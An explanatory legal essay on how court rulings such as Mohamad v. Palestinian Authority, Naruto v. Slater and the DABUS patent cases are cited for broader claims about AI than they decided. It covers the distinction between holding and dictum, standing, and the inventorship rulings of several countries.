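# How AI court cases are cited for causes they did not decide

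## What a court ruling decides and what it can be cited for

Courts in the United States and elsewhere have begun to decide disputes about artificial intelligence (AI), such as whether a patent application may name software as the inventor, who counts as the author of a picture that a program generated, whether a family's suit against a chatbot company may go ahead, and whether developers may train models on copyrighted books. In most of these cases the court decided a narrow question, often about one word in one statute. Later judges, lawyers, companies and legislators drafting bills tend to cite the rulings for broader claims, such as that AI is only a tool or that a machine learns the way a person does. Some of these citations are sound, but in others the writer over-reads the ruling, which means relying on it for more than the court decided.

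In a dispute about AI, a patent court correctly relied on an earlier torture case that did not involve computers. The torture case illustrates the difference between what a ruling decides and what it can be cited for.

### One word in a torture statute

In 1995 Azzam Rahim, a naturalised US citizen, visited the West Bank. According to his relatives, Palestinian Authority intelligence officers arrested him, took him to a prison in Jericho, and tortured and killed him. The relatives sued the Authority and the Palestine Liberation Organization under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims for damages against "an individual" who tortures or kills under the authority of a foreign nation. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), all nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that the suit had to fail because both defendants were organisations.

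The holding of a case is the answer the court had to give to decide the dispute before it. In this case, Justice Sotomayor stated the holding as "the term 'individual' as used in the Act encompasses only natural persons", meaning human beings. The Supreme Court's holdings on federal law bind every other court in the country, and a federal appeals court's holdings bind the trial courts beneath it. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even those on the same court. Such rulings, like those from foreign countries, are persuasive authority, which a later court may follow but need not.

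A remark in a ruling is a dictum if the result did not depend on it, and a dictum binds no one. Near the end of *Mohamad*, the justices wrote that "there are no doubt valid arguments" for letting victims sue organisations. A campaigner could quote that to Congress, but no court has to follow it. *Thaler v. Hirshfeld* (2021), an AI case, also contains a dictum. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, found that patent law requires a human inventor, then added that AI might one day become sophisticated enough to "satisfy accepted meanings of inventorship". She would have reached the same result without the remark. Yet IPWatchdog's *U.S. District Court Holds that AI Algorithms Cannot Be Listed as Inventors*, a news report on the ruling, featured it above the opening paragraph.

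A holding can be hard to distinguish from dictum. The *Mohamad* opinion notes that, when Congress was drafting the Act, a House committee replaced "person" with "individuals" to make clear that the bill did not cover corporations. The Court wrote that it did not need this history, and Justice Scalia declined to join the part of the opinion that discussed it. Justice Breyer thought the history was needed because he found the word "individual" too open to settle the case alone.

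### What a ruling takes for granted

*Mohamad* ended on a motion to dismiss, a request to throw out a case at the start. On such a motion, a US court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers only whether the law would provide a remedy. No judge in the case therefore decided whether Palestinian officers tortured Rahim. When a court denies a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff wins only permission to continue. A court can also rule by summary judgment, later in the case but before trial, if the parties have no real dispute about the facts that matter.

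Parties also narrow a case by conceding points. Rahim's relatives accepted that nobody could use the Act to sue a foreign state, so the justices did not have to decide that question. A party that fails to raise an argument in time usually loses the right to make it, which lawyers call waiver, and a court that says nothing about a waived argument has not ruled on it. Courts also leave some other points undecided. The defendants in *Mohamad* had also argued that the alleged acts did not take place under the authority of a foreign nation. The lower courts never addressed this argument, and the U.S. Supreme Court expressly offered no opinion on it.

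The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases. A losing party petitions for certiorari, and the Court hears the appeal if four of the nine justices want to. It took *Mohamad* because the appeals courts disagreed. Three had ruled out suits against corporations or other organisations, and a fourth had allowed them against corporations. Denial of certiorari means only that the Court will not hear the case. The Court may think the lower court was wrong and still prefer to wait. Baker Botts' *AI as a Tool, not a Legal Actor*, a law firm's client note of May 2026, mentions that the Court declined on 2 March 2026 to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about copyright in a machine-made picture. The appeals court's ruling stands, but the denial does not make it binding on any other courts.

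People outside a case can address the judges through an amicus curiae ("friend of the court") brief. An engineer with a portfolio of 31 inventions that use AI filed one in the Virginia patent case. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia accepted it but said in a footnote that it was "not of help". Even when a court accepts a brief, the arguments in it carry authority only if the judges adopt them.

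### Companies as persons, software as agents

A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights or duties in its own name. A company, for example, can own a building, sign a lease and sue its landlord. The Dictionary Act, a general guide to the wording of federal statutes, defines "person" to include corporations, partnerships and several other bodies "as well as individuals", unless the context indicates otherwise. Legal personhood is a practical arrangement that does not imply a mind, and who or what counts as a person varies from statute to statute. The Congress that wrote "individual" in the torture Act also created a remedy for victims of international terrorism, and there it defined "person" to include "any individual or entity" able to hold an interest in property.

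The word "agent" causes more trouble, because people use it of AI in three senses that have little to do with one another.

Computer scientists use "agent" for a system that perceives and acts. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a rational agent picks whatever action it expects to score best on its performance measure, given what it has perceived and the knowledge built into it. A chess program fits this definition. "AI agent" now refers more narrowly to software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts language models as "copilots", which produce content on request, with agents as "autopilots", which plan and act towards a goal. Neither usage implies that the system has any legal status.

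In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another, the principal. The agent's acts can bind the principal or make the principal liable. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the examples of an estate agent who negotiates a house purchase and a whiskey bar manager who orders mocktail supplies for January on the bar's behalf. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, requires that both sides consent and that the agent act under the principal's control. Desai and Riedl describe an assistant who must get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss doesn't name a courier, and the assistant pays $150 for one when another service would have cost $75. If a reasonable person could have believed that the boss would agree, the assistant had implied authority and the boss must repay the money. An agent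 who exceeds that authority can be personally liable.

Software does not fit this scheme because it cannot consent and has no money of its own to lose or recover. The Restatement's commentary classes computer programs, like animals, as instrumentalities of the people who use them, and its notes cite a robbery case in which a dog counted as a dangerous weapon. In *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, Powell points out that the drafters added the words "at present", and argues that the law should go further and recognise autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency law. Desai and Riedl think equating computer agents with human ones is a mistake. Both are arguments about what the law should do, and neither establishes a holding.

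Philosophers also use "moral agent" to mean a being that can answer for what it does and deserve blame for it. Part of agency law relies on a similar idea, because it disciplines agents by making them fear liability. Desai and Riedl observe that software has no awareness of penalties. A court would not recognise the negative scores that a model receives in training as punishment. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for harm involving AI agents, draws on the philosophy of shared action but disclaims the idea that AI systems are human co-agents "in the full moral or legal sense".

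TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes the security technologist Bruce Schneier as saying that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". The first "agents" are software and the second are legal representatives, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Schneier wants a business to answer for its software as it would for its staff. A court could reach that result by treating the software as the business's equipment. Such a ruling would not establish that the software is an agent in law, or even at fault, but it would be easy to cite as if it did.

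### Suits brought to change the law

Some people who sue want a general rule more than a remedy. Strategic litigation, or a test case, is a suit chosen and run to change the law or public policy, not just to benefit the client.

The Ninth Circuit's *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2019) is an example with an odd connection to AI. Tony was a tiger caged at a Louisiana truck stop. In 2017 the Fund, a non-profit that sues on behalf of animals, heard that he was ill and asked the department for its inspection records. It sought priority under a rule covering requests where delay could threaten "the life or physical safety of an individual". The department replied that Tony was not an individual. The Fund sued for a declaration that the word includes animals.

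Tony's owner had him put down that October, and the last 43 pages of records arrived four days later. That would have ended an ordinary dispute over documents, but the judges let the case continue because the Fund was challenging the department's standing practice and had made similar requests about a zoo in Puerto Rico and some arctic foxes in Maryland. They then ruled against the Fund, holding that a tiger is not an "individual" under this rule. The decision is binding across the western states, though the Fund's own page on the suit, *Tony the Tiger*, is subtitled "The Individual". A failed test case can leave its sponsor with a worse precedent than before, and other people can then use that precedent for purposes the sponsor never intended.

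### Four questions for a citation

Someone who wants to know whether a ruling supports a claim can get most of the way with four questions.

1. What was in dispute? The holding extends no further than the question the court had to answer.
2. What did the parties concede or leave unchallenged? A court that assumes a point because nobody contested it has not decided that point.
3. At what stage did the court rule? Before hearing evidence a judge can settle what a statute means, but not what happened.
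4. Which court read which text? The answer shows who has to follow the ruling, and whether the words in the new dispute are the same words.

The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, cited *Mohamad* soundly in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), where it had to decide whether an AI system could be an inventor. The Patent Act defines an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered something, but it doesn't define "individual". Neither does the Torture Victim Protection Act, the statute at issue in *Mohamad*. The judges took from *Mohamad* the presumption that "individual" in a federal statute means a human being unless Congress has given some indication otherwise. They looked for such an indication in the Patent Act and found evidence of the opposite, since the Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself".

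That second step justifies the borrowing. Both cases concerned the meaning of "individual" in statutes that Congress wrote without defining the word, and the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted it first. Rahim's relatives had conceded that "human being" is an ordinary meaning of the word, but the Court independently checked dictionaries, common speech and the Dictionary Act, so its definition does not rest on the concession. The early stage of the case does not matter either, because the word's meaning does not depend on what happened in Jericho. The patent judges did not borrow the arguments that applied only to torture, such as the point that the torture statute uses "individual" five times in one sentence, four of them for the victim, and only a human being can be a victim of torture.

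*Mohamad* contrasted human beings with organisations, and nobody in it was thinking about machines, but its reasoning concerned what "individual" ordinarily means. That is why the Ninth Circuit could apply it to a tiger, in a decision the patent judges also cited. Justice Breyer's reservation is a stronger objection to applying the case to machines. Anyone who agrees with him that the word alone proves too little needs separate evidence about the Patent Act, because the drafting history of the torture Act has no bearing on inventors. The Patent Act's pronouns provide some of that evidence.

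The Federal Circuit overstated the holding in *Mohamad* when it wrote that the Supreme Court "has held" that "individual" in statutes refers to human beings unless Congress indicates otherwise. The stated holding covers only the Torture Victim Protection Act, and the general presumption is part of the Court's reasoning. The difference matters little, because the result depended on that reasoning and lower courts follow reasoning of that kind.

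The borrowed definition of "individual" does not directly apply where a statute says "person" or "whoever". Companies can infringe patents under the word "whoever", but the Federal Circuit said this does not show who can invent. The definition does not govern state or foreign law, and Congress can change it by amending the statute. It is also not evidence of what AI systems can do, which the patent judges said they did not need to consider.

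Baker Botts goes beyond these limits when it cites the inventor and author rulings, along with a case about a cloned voice, for the theme that AI is not a legal actor capable of "bearing responsibility" for intellectual property or disputes over it. The inventor and author cases concerned whom the law credits for a work, not who pays when an AI system infringes someone's rights. In the voice case, the judge applied the ordinary trademark rules, and the firm itself notes that no court has yet faced a case of a non-human using a trademark in commerce.

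## Naruto v. Slater: an animal-rights suit later cited about machines

In 2011 David Slater, a British wildlife photographer, left his camera unattended in a reserve on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, and a crested macaque apparently used it to photograph itself. In December 2014 Slater published the pictures in a book that named him and his company as the copyright owners, although one caption described a macaque that "smiles at itself while pressing the shutter button". In 2015 People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an animal-rights group, sued for copyright infringement in the name of the macaque, Naruto.

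Lawyers and officials now cite *Naruto v. Slater* in disputes over whether AI-generated pictures can have copyright. The case was about photographs a monkey took with a camera, and no AI was involved. The appeal court decided that a monkey cannot sue under the Copyright Act. Most of the later citations depend on whether a monkey can be an author, which the court did not decide.

### The trial judge's ruling on authorship

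PETA and Antje Engelhardt, a primatologist who had studied Naruto since his birth, sued as his "next friends". A next friend runs a lawsuit for someone who cannot, usually a child or an adult without mental capacity, and does not become a party to it. They asked for the defendants' profits from the pictures, an order against further sales, and permission to manage the copyright on Naruto's behalf.

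Because the defendants moved to dismiss, Judge Orrick (2016), in *Naruto v. David John Slater et al*, accepted as true that Naruto had pressed the shutter on purpose and understood how doing so changed his reflection in the lens. Nobody ever tested these claims against evidence. Above the Law's *When a Crested Macaque Is a Necessary Party* (2018) mentions a continuing dispute over which macaque took the pictures.

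Orrick had to decide whether the Copyright Act gave Naruto a right to sue. The next friends argued that anyone who creates an "original work of authorship" has that right, so they needed to allege only that Naruto was the author. Orrick therefore had to consider the meaning of "author", which the Act does not define. He found that the Act does not mention animals and that higher courts had referred to "persons" or "human beings" when discussing authorship. He also drew on the Compendium, the US Copyright Office's manual on what it will register. The December 2014 edition gave "a photograph taken by a monkey" as an example of something the Office would refuse.

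Orrick concluded that "Naruto is not an 'author' within the meaning of the Copyright Act" and dismissed the suit. He was responding to the next friends' main argument, so this was more than a passing remark, but it was still only a trial judge's ruling and did not settle who, if anyone, owned the pictures. Slater maintained that he owned them because he had made them possible, but Kravets (2016) reported for Ars Technica that this claim was not before the judge.

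### The settlement that the judges would not accept

PETA appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Engelhardt then withdrew. Three judges heard argument in July 2017 and, by Above the Law's account, gave PETA's lawyer a hard time. The parties settled two months later. PETA (2017) announced that Slater would give 25 per cent of his future gross revenue from the pictures to charities that protect crested macaques. According to PetaPixel's *Photographer Settles ‘Monkey Selfie’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2017), Slater had said earlier that year that the suit had ruined him financially.

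When they settled, both sides asked the appeal judges to dismiss the case and throw out Orrick's decision, according to WGBH's *Monkey Selfie Lawsuit Ends With Settlement Between PETA, Photographer* (2017). If the judges had agreed, PETA could have brought its next animal case without that loss on record.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed the request in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae of CEI in Naruto v. Slater*. It relied on a Supreme Court rule that a party who settles gives up the appeal and normally cannot have the lower court's judgment erased. PETA had argued that this would be unfair to Naruto, who was not a party to the settlement. The institute replied that either PETA spoke for Naruto and had settled his claims, or it had settled only for itself and the judges could still rule on his claims. PETA's side answered in *Naruto Opposition* that the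 institute had filed late to attack PETA's motives and had called the claims frivolous without explaining why.

On 13 April 2018 the judges refused the parties' request, which had come only after oral argument, when they had already put considerable work into the case. Above the Law quotes their warning about "strategic behavior" by "institutional litigants", organisations that care more about how the law develops than about who wins a particular case. The judges wrote that a decision would prevent the parties from "manipulating precedent in a way that suits their institutional preferences".

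### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The ruling followed ten days later, and the Animal Legal & Historical Center publishes it online. Judge Bea, writing for himself and one colleague, began with the question of whether a monkey may sue people and companies for copyright infringement. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, the right to bring the claim, and Naruto needed it under both the Constitution and the Copyright Act.

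Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes in which the plaintiff has suffered a concrete harm that a judgment could put right. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued the government over naval sonar on behalf of all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins. The Ninth Circuit found nothing in Article III to stop an animal from suing if a statute allowed it. In *Naruto*, Bea and his colleague thought *Cetacean* was wrong but had to follow it. The complaint alleged that Naruto was the author and owner of the pictures and had lost money, which was enough for constitutional standing under *Cetacean*. The judges accepted the claim of authorship at this step without examining it.

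Naruto lost on statutory grounds. *Cetacean* also held that an animal can sue under an Act of Congress only if the Act plainly says so, and the Copyright Act doesn't mention animals. The judges found further support in the Act's provisions letting an author's "children" and "widow or widower" inherit certain rights, because such words "all imply humanity and necessarily exclude animals".

The right to sue is separate from authorship. A novelist who sells her copyright outright is still the author, but the right to sue over pirated copies passes to the buyer. The *Cetacean* rule would have defeated Naruto's suit even if everyone had agreed that he was the author, because the rule depends on whether Congress mentioned animals as plaintiffs.

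The family terms are the ruling's best support for a claim about authorship, since the Copyright Act applies them to an author's relatives. That support is limited, because companies don't marry or have grandchildren either, and they routinely sue for copyright infringement. PETA made a version of this point. The judges answered that the Supreme Court treats companies as persons, and that humans, not animals, form and own them. Humans also build and own AI systems, so that answer does not apply neatly to machines. Unlike a company, an AI system is not an association of people, but the judges had no reason to consider what would follow from that difference.

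### PETA as next friend

All three judges rejected PETA's claim to be Naruto's next friend. A next friend must have a significant relationship with the person it represents, and PETA had not claimed to be closer to Naruto than to any other animal. The judges also found that no statute or court rule lets anyone act as next friend to an animal. Bea and his colleague concluded that this did not end the case, because the whales in *Cetacean* had not had a next friend either.

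In a long footnote, the judges questioned the settlement. They could not see what claims PETA had settled, since the suit was supposed to be about Naruto's claims and he had not settled anything. They wrote that PETA seemed to have dropped him to prevent a ruling "adverse to PETA's institutional interests", and to be using him as "an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals". They wondered whether Naruto might sue PETA if he could understand what had happened.

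Judge N. R. Smith wrote separately and called the suit frivolous. He thought a federal court has no power to hear a case without a proper next friend, so his colleagues should not have reached the Copyright Act. He worried that interest groups would use such suits for their own aims, and wrote that "we have no idea whether animals or objects wish to own copyrights". His mention of "objects" is the closest any judge in the case came to discussing machines. It comes in a passage about next friends, and is not binding because his opinion was separate.

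### From a monkey's lawsuit to AI pictures

People connected the case with AI before there was a ruling to cite. After the April order, Above the Law predicted that the decision might affect works by robots and AI programs. Wolters Kluwer's *Monkey business finally settled* drew a "general rule" about "non-human actors" from the dispute, although the settlement decided no legal question and Orrick's ruling had concerned only a monkey.

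Banner Witcoff's *Monkey See, Monkey Do* (2018), a law firm's note from the week after the ruling, was more careful. It kept to the subject of the ruling, suggesting only that someone might argue by analogy that there is no statutory standing to sue over the copying of AI-created works. The analogy is still weak, because the plaintiff in a dispute over an AI picture will be a human or a company, and neither needs special permission from Congress to sue.

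The Copyright Office's citations matter most, because the Office decides which works to register. In February 2022 its Review Board refused to register a picture that Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, said his software had made by itself. That refusal led to *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes the Board's reasoning, which cites *Naruto* for the proposition that "a monkey cannot register a copyright in photos it captures with a camera". The Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), which tells applicants how to register works that contain AI material, repeats the statement and says that the Ninth Circuit "held" it.

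The Ninth Circuit did not hold that. Nobody in *Naruto* had applied to register the pictures, and PETA had told Judge Orrick that works made abroad did not need registration. The Copyright Office partly concedes this in a footnote to its guidance, adding that the case was "decided on other grounds".

Two years later, the main text of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) made the broader claim that the Ninth Circuit had held that photographs a monkey took "could not be protected by copyright". If that were right, Slater could not own the copyright either, yet neither court considered his claim. Here too the footnote is more accurate than the text, because it attributes the "not an 'author'" sentence to Orrick and describes the appeal as "finding that monkey cannot sue for copyright infringement".

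The claim in the 2025 text is weak on three of the four questions for testing a citation. The appeal was about who may sue, the judges took Naruto's authorship from the complaint, and they ruled before anyone had produced evidence of how the pictures were made. The claim is stronger on the question of which court read which text, because both courts interpreted the Copyright Act, which also governs AI pictures. But Thaler sued in Washington, D.C., outside the Ninth Circuit, so *Naruto* could only be persuasive authority there.

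Later writers tended to repeat the Office's text without its footnotes. Schwabe, a law firm, told clients in its summary of the 2025 report that "the ruling in *Naruto v. Slater*" had stated that a monkey is not an author. It did not specify which of the two rulings it meant, and a reader could easily assume it was the appeal court's. *The Copyright Office and the First AI Reports* (2025), a journal article, cites "the 2018 monkey selfies case" as an example of courts reading the word "authors" in the Constitution to mean humans. The only part of the Constitution the 2018 judges discussed was Article III, and on that point they ruled for the monkey. *A New Dawn for Copyright?*, a note by the law firm Manatt, opens with a joke comparing AI to Naruto but correctly attributes the policy of refusing to register non-human works to the Copyright Office.

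The trial judge in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* also treated *Naruto* more carefully than the Copyright Office did. She acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit had decided the case on standing, not on whether the picture could be copyrighted, then used the Copyright Act's references to family members as evidence of whom Congress meant to protect. That is a reasonable use of persuasive authority, though the difficulty about companies remains.

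The Office's use of the case is also somewhat circular. Orrick relied partly on the Office's Compendium when he ruled that Naruto was not an author, and the Office now quotes Orrick to support the same rule. In its 2023 guidance, the Office presents its human-authorship policy as based on *Naruto*, "among others", but traces that policy back to 1973, long before the case.

None of this makes the policy wrong. The Office has better authority for it, including *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), about a book whose words supposedly came from spirits. In that case, the Ninth Circuit did consider what copyright protects and required "some element of human creativity".

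### What the suit cost the animal-rights cause

PETA got a great deal of publicity and a promise of money for macaque charities. In *Settlement Reached*, an article on PETA's website, Toliver called the suit groundbreaking and promised more litigation to establish legal rights for animals.

The appeal left PETA with a worse precedent. PETA had tried to erase a trial ruling that bound no other court, but it ended up with an appeal ruling that binds every federal trial court in the western states. The judges also awarded Slater his legal fees for the appeal, left the amount to the trial court, and did not say whether the settlement would stop him from collecting. Banner Witcoff thought the fees might deter similar groups, and that the next-friend discussion would make it harder for them to sue based on their mission alone. PETA could have tried to fix that part of its case, since Orrick had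 allowed 20 days for an amended complaint. But PETA and Engelhardt agreed not to file one, apparently to get a faster appeal. When PETA's lawyer later suggested adding facts about its relationship with Naruto, the judges held PETA to that agreement.

The suit also put *Cetacean* at risk, the only decision the judges knew of that gave animals constitutional standing. Bea and his colleague urged the full court to reconsider it. A judge called for a vote on rehearing the case before a larger panel, but the proposal failed to win a majority, as the court announced in a short order of 31 August, the Ninth Circuit's *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). *Cetacean* therefore remained in force, and the Federalist Society's *Do Animals (or Humans Claiming to Represent Them) Have Constitutional Standing* (2018) pointed out that animals could still have constitutional standing in the Ninth Circuit.

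Judge Smith was the harshest of the three judges about the suit, but his approach would have given PETA much of what it wanted from the settlement. He would have dismissed the appeal and vacated Orrick's ruling on the Copyright Act. The Copyright Office would then have had no ruling on Naruto's copyright claim to cite against machine authorship.

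## The DABUS patent applications

Stephen Thaler, the computer scientist whose machine-made picture the Copyright Office refused to register, also brought the best-known AI patent cases. He owns an AI system called DABUS, which he says invented a food container and a flashing light on its own. Since 2018 he has applied for patents that would name DABUS as the inventor and himself as the owner. This is much less than PETA sought for the monkey, which was ownership of his photographs.

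The applications are test cases that grew out of the work of Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey who also helped argue Thaler's appeal in the UK Supreme Court. His articles appear on The Artificial Inventor Project's reading list, *Resources*. According to *Patent*, the project's own account of the litigation, the group had filed in 18 jurisdictions by March 2026, and eight had refused with no further right of appeal, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan.

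Most of the courts held that the patent statute before them required an inventor to be a human being. Commentators have cited both Thaler's wins and his losses for much more than that.

### The argument for naming DABUS

DABUS stands for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience". It consists of many artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting numerical weights. Each network represents a concept in words or images. Random disturbances link the networks into new chains, and the system strengthens some of these as memories. Thaler began training it by presenting basic concepts. DABUS supposedly invented a container and a light. The container's wall has repeating pits and bulges, which let several containers lock together and make them easier to grip. The light flashes about four times a second in a pattern meant to attract attention.

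The project's legal argument has five steps.

1. No human did enough to count as the inventor. A human who had done what DABUS did would have counted as the only inventor, at any rate in the United States and Britain.
2. An applicant must be truthful about who the inventor is, so the form should name DABUS.
3. An inventor need not own the patent. Companies own most patents, usually because their employees made the inventions.
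4. DABUS cannot own anything. The project states that it "does not have any rights, including any property rights".
5. Thaler owns the inventions because he owns DABUS. This step relies on accession, the rule that the owner of a thing owns what it produces, as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf.

The project also argues that patents would encourage people to build inventive machines and publish the results instead of keeping them secret. It wants the machine credited to protect human inventors, who lose out if other people can claim credit for work they did not do. None of these arguments requires DABUS to be a legal person or to have a mind.

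To test whether an AI could be an inventor under patent law, Thaler had to tell patent offices that he was not the inventor. Most of the judges then ruled on the assumption that DABUS had produced the inventions by itself, without examining whether it had.

### South Africa's patent and Australia's reversal

South Africa granted the first patent in 2021, naming DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the owner. The country's patent office checks the formalities of an application but not whether the invention deserves a patent. The project points out that naming an inventor is one of those formalities. But Kangxin's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim*, an article mainly about the UK litigation, notes that the office does not examine what applicants on the international route say about inventorship, and calls the significance of the grant "overblown". That seems right, because an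 office that accepts a name without examining it has not decided whether a machine can invent.

The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit gave South Africa's patent grant no weight in Thaler's case. The judges noted that the South African office had not been interpreting the US Patent Act, as Inside Global Tech reports in *Federal Circuit Rules That Under the Patent Act an Inventor Must Be Human* (2022).

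Thaler's victory in Australia, about a week after the South African grant, came in a reasoned court judgment. The Australian patent office had treated his application as lapsed because he had not named a human inventor. In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia set that decision aside. He observed that "inventor" is an agent noun, a word formed from a verb to describe whoever or whatever performs the action. "Dishwasher" and "lawnmower" are also agent nouns, as is "computer", which once meant a person who did calculations. The Australian Act does not define "inventor" or expressly exclude machines, and its stated object is to promote innovation.

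A dishwasher is an "agent" in this grammatical sense, which is unrelated to the agents of computer science, agency law or moral philosophy. Beach was prepared to call DABUS artificial intelligence "without anthropomorphising its algorithms", and thought it only semi-autonomous. He wrote that a machine cannot apply for a patent, own one or assign one. He thought Thaler had at least an apparent claim to the inventions because Thaler owned and controlled DABUS and possessed what it produced. Yet Beach also asked, "Why cannot our own creations also create?", which is easy to quote without these qualifications.

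Five judges of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously reversed the ruling less than nine months later, in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022). Under the Australian Act, a patent can go only to a person who is the inventor or to someone whose claim goes back to the inventor. The judges reasoned that something with no legal identity cannot assign anything, so any claim has to begin with a human inventor. They also thought Beach had started from a policy he found desirable and then treated it as the purpose of the Act. The High Court of Australia declined to hear a further appeal.

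The five judges did not reject accession. They thought Thaler might well have rights to what DABUS produced, but that these could not help him without a human inventor. They also did not decide whether there was a human inventor. Both sides had agreed that Thaler was not the inventor, but the judges said this was a question of law that "has not been explored in this litigation and remains undecided". If anyone had raised it, the judges might have had to consider that Thaler owned the source code and the computer and paid to run them.

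The judges wrote that two earlier Australian cases had assumed "human agency" in the making of an invention. Those cases were not about machines, and the remark describes what patent law had taken for granted, so it would be poor authority for a claim that AI systems cannot act.

### The question left open in the United States

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that an inventor under the US Patent Act must be a human being, relying partly on *Mohamad*. Thaler had cited a provision that how an invention is made does not count against a patent. Judge Stark answered that a rule about how an invention is made "does not trump" one about who may be an inventor (quoted in Fed Circuit Blog, 2022). He also called Thaler's policy arguments speculative. The US Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 24 April 2023.

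The judges expressly left open whether people who invent something with the help of AI can patent it. The law firm Foley (2022) took this to mean that a patent remained possible. Another law firm's article, Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022), said it perhaps suggested that people who "co-invent" with AI might lose their chance of one. Foley's reading is safer, because the court did not hint at an answer by declining to give one.

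Applicants were already using AI, so the US Patent and Trademark Office had to decide whether inventions made with its help could be patented. According to National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Holds AI Cannot Be Inventor Under Patent Act* (2023), the Office asked for public comments by 15 May 2023. In February 2024 it issued guidance under which the use of AI did not rule out a patent, but each named inventor had to have contributed significantly to the invention. The Office took its test for a significant contribution from disputes between human co-inventors. Owning or overseeing the AI system was not enough alone, and a person who only recognised that its output was an invention would not necessarily qualify.

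In November 2025 the Office replaced that guidance. The revised version treats AI systems as instruments, comparable to laboratory equipment or research databases. The co-inventor test now applies only to collaboration between humans. When one person works with AI, the Office asks the traditional question of whether that person conceived the invention, meaning that they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in their own mind. Neither version allows an applicant to name a machine as an inventor.

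The guidance instructs patent examiners and does not bind the courts. The description of AI as an instrument is the Office's own answer to a question that the Federal Circuit did not decide in *Thaler v. Vidal*, so the case is not authority for it.

### The UK Supreme Court and the second attempt

The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the applications in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). The Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and Lord Kitchin, writing for all five judges, found that this could only mean a natural person. Thaler had therefore failed to name an inventor. The Act also requires an applicant who is not the inventor to explain how he acquired the right to a patent, and Kitchin held that owning DABUS was not an adequate explanation.

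This was the fullest rejection of accession in any of the cases. Kitchin wrote that the doctrine covers new tangible property that comes from existing tangible property, such as a cow's calf. An idea for a container is not tangible. The project's examples of accession include intangible property such as bitcoin and a business's goodwill, and Beach had believed that a person could possess an invention. But even if Kitchin had agreed with him about property, Thaler would still have had a problem, because the right to a patent comes from the 1977 Act, under which every claim to a patent must trace back to an inventor, and DABUS was not one.

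Kitchin said explicitly that the appeal did not concern whether advances made by autonomous machines should be patentable, or whether the meaning of "inventor" should be widened to include machines. Nobody had investigated whether DABUS created the inventions, because the patent office had to accept Thaler's account. The judgment is therefore not evidence that a machine invented anything or that machines cannot invent.

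He added that Thaler had never claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool". If he had, the outcome "might well have been different". The remark is a dictum, but an applicant could reasonably treat it as advice.

Two days later, Thaler named himself as the inventor in a divisional application, which is split off from an earlier application and keeps its filing date. He had filed it in 2022 with a statement that he could identify no inventor. Kangxin notes that the new form still credited DABUS with the invention. According to the project, Thaler argued that he had caused the invention to be made, and that this was enough. The patent office refused the application, the High Court dismissed his appeal in 2025, and the Court of Appeal declined to hear the case. Kitchin had imagined an applicant who claimed the invention as his own work with a tool, but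 Thaler still claimed that the machine did the inventing.

### Germany and Switzerland: accepting Thaler instead

The project counts Germany and Switzerland among its successes, but judges in both countries refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. Thaler succeeded only with a fallback request that named him as the inventor.

In Germany, Thaler made four requests, in order of preference. He first asked to name DABUS as the inventor, and second to name no one. Third, he offered to name himself and add a sentence to the patent description saying that DABUS had created the invention. Fourth, he offered to name himself as the person who had prompted DABUS to generate it. The Federal Patent Court accepted only the fourth request. Thaler appealed against the refusals, and the president of the patent office appealed against the acceptance. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court,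 dismissed both appeals in *DABUS* (2024).

The judges held that only a natural person can be an inventor, and that an applicant can and must name one even if AI helped to find the invention. A human contribution that significantly influenced the overall result is enough to make someone the inventor, even if it was not itself inventive. The judges accepted Thaler's wording because it presented DABUS as the means he had used, and they considered the extra words about prompting legally irrelevant.

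The project gives a more generous account, reporting that the court held "AI-generated inventions were patentable" and that under German law a human inventor "need only cause an invention to be made". The judges did not go that far on either point. They left open whether the use of AI might mean that an invention lacks an inventive step, which requires that it not be obvious to a specialist, and they wrote that naming an inventor does not presuppose that the invention is patentable. The idea of causing the invention came from Thaler's form. The judges did not decide what kind of contribution a person must make, how large it must be, or whether owning the system would be enough. They noted that the patent office cannot check at this stage whether an applicant has named the right person.

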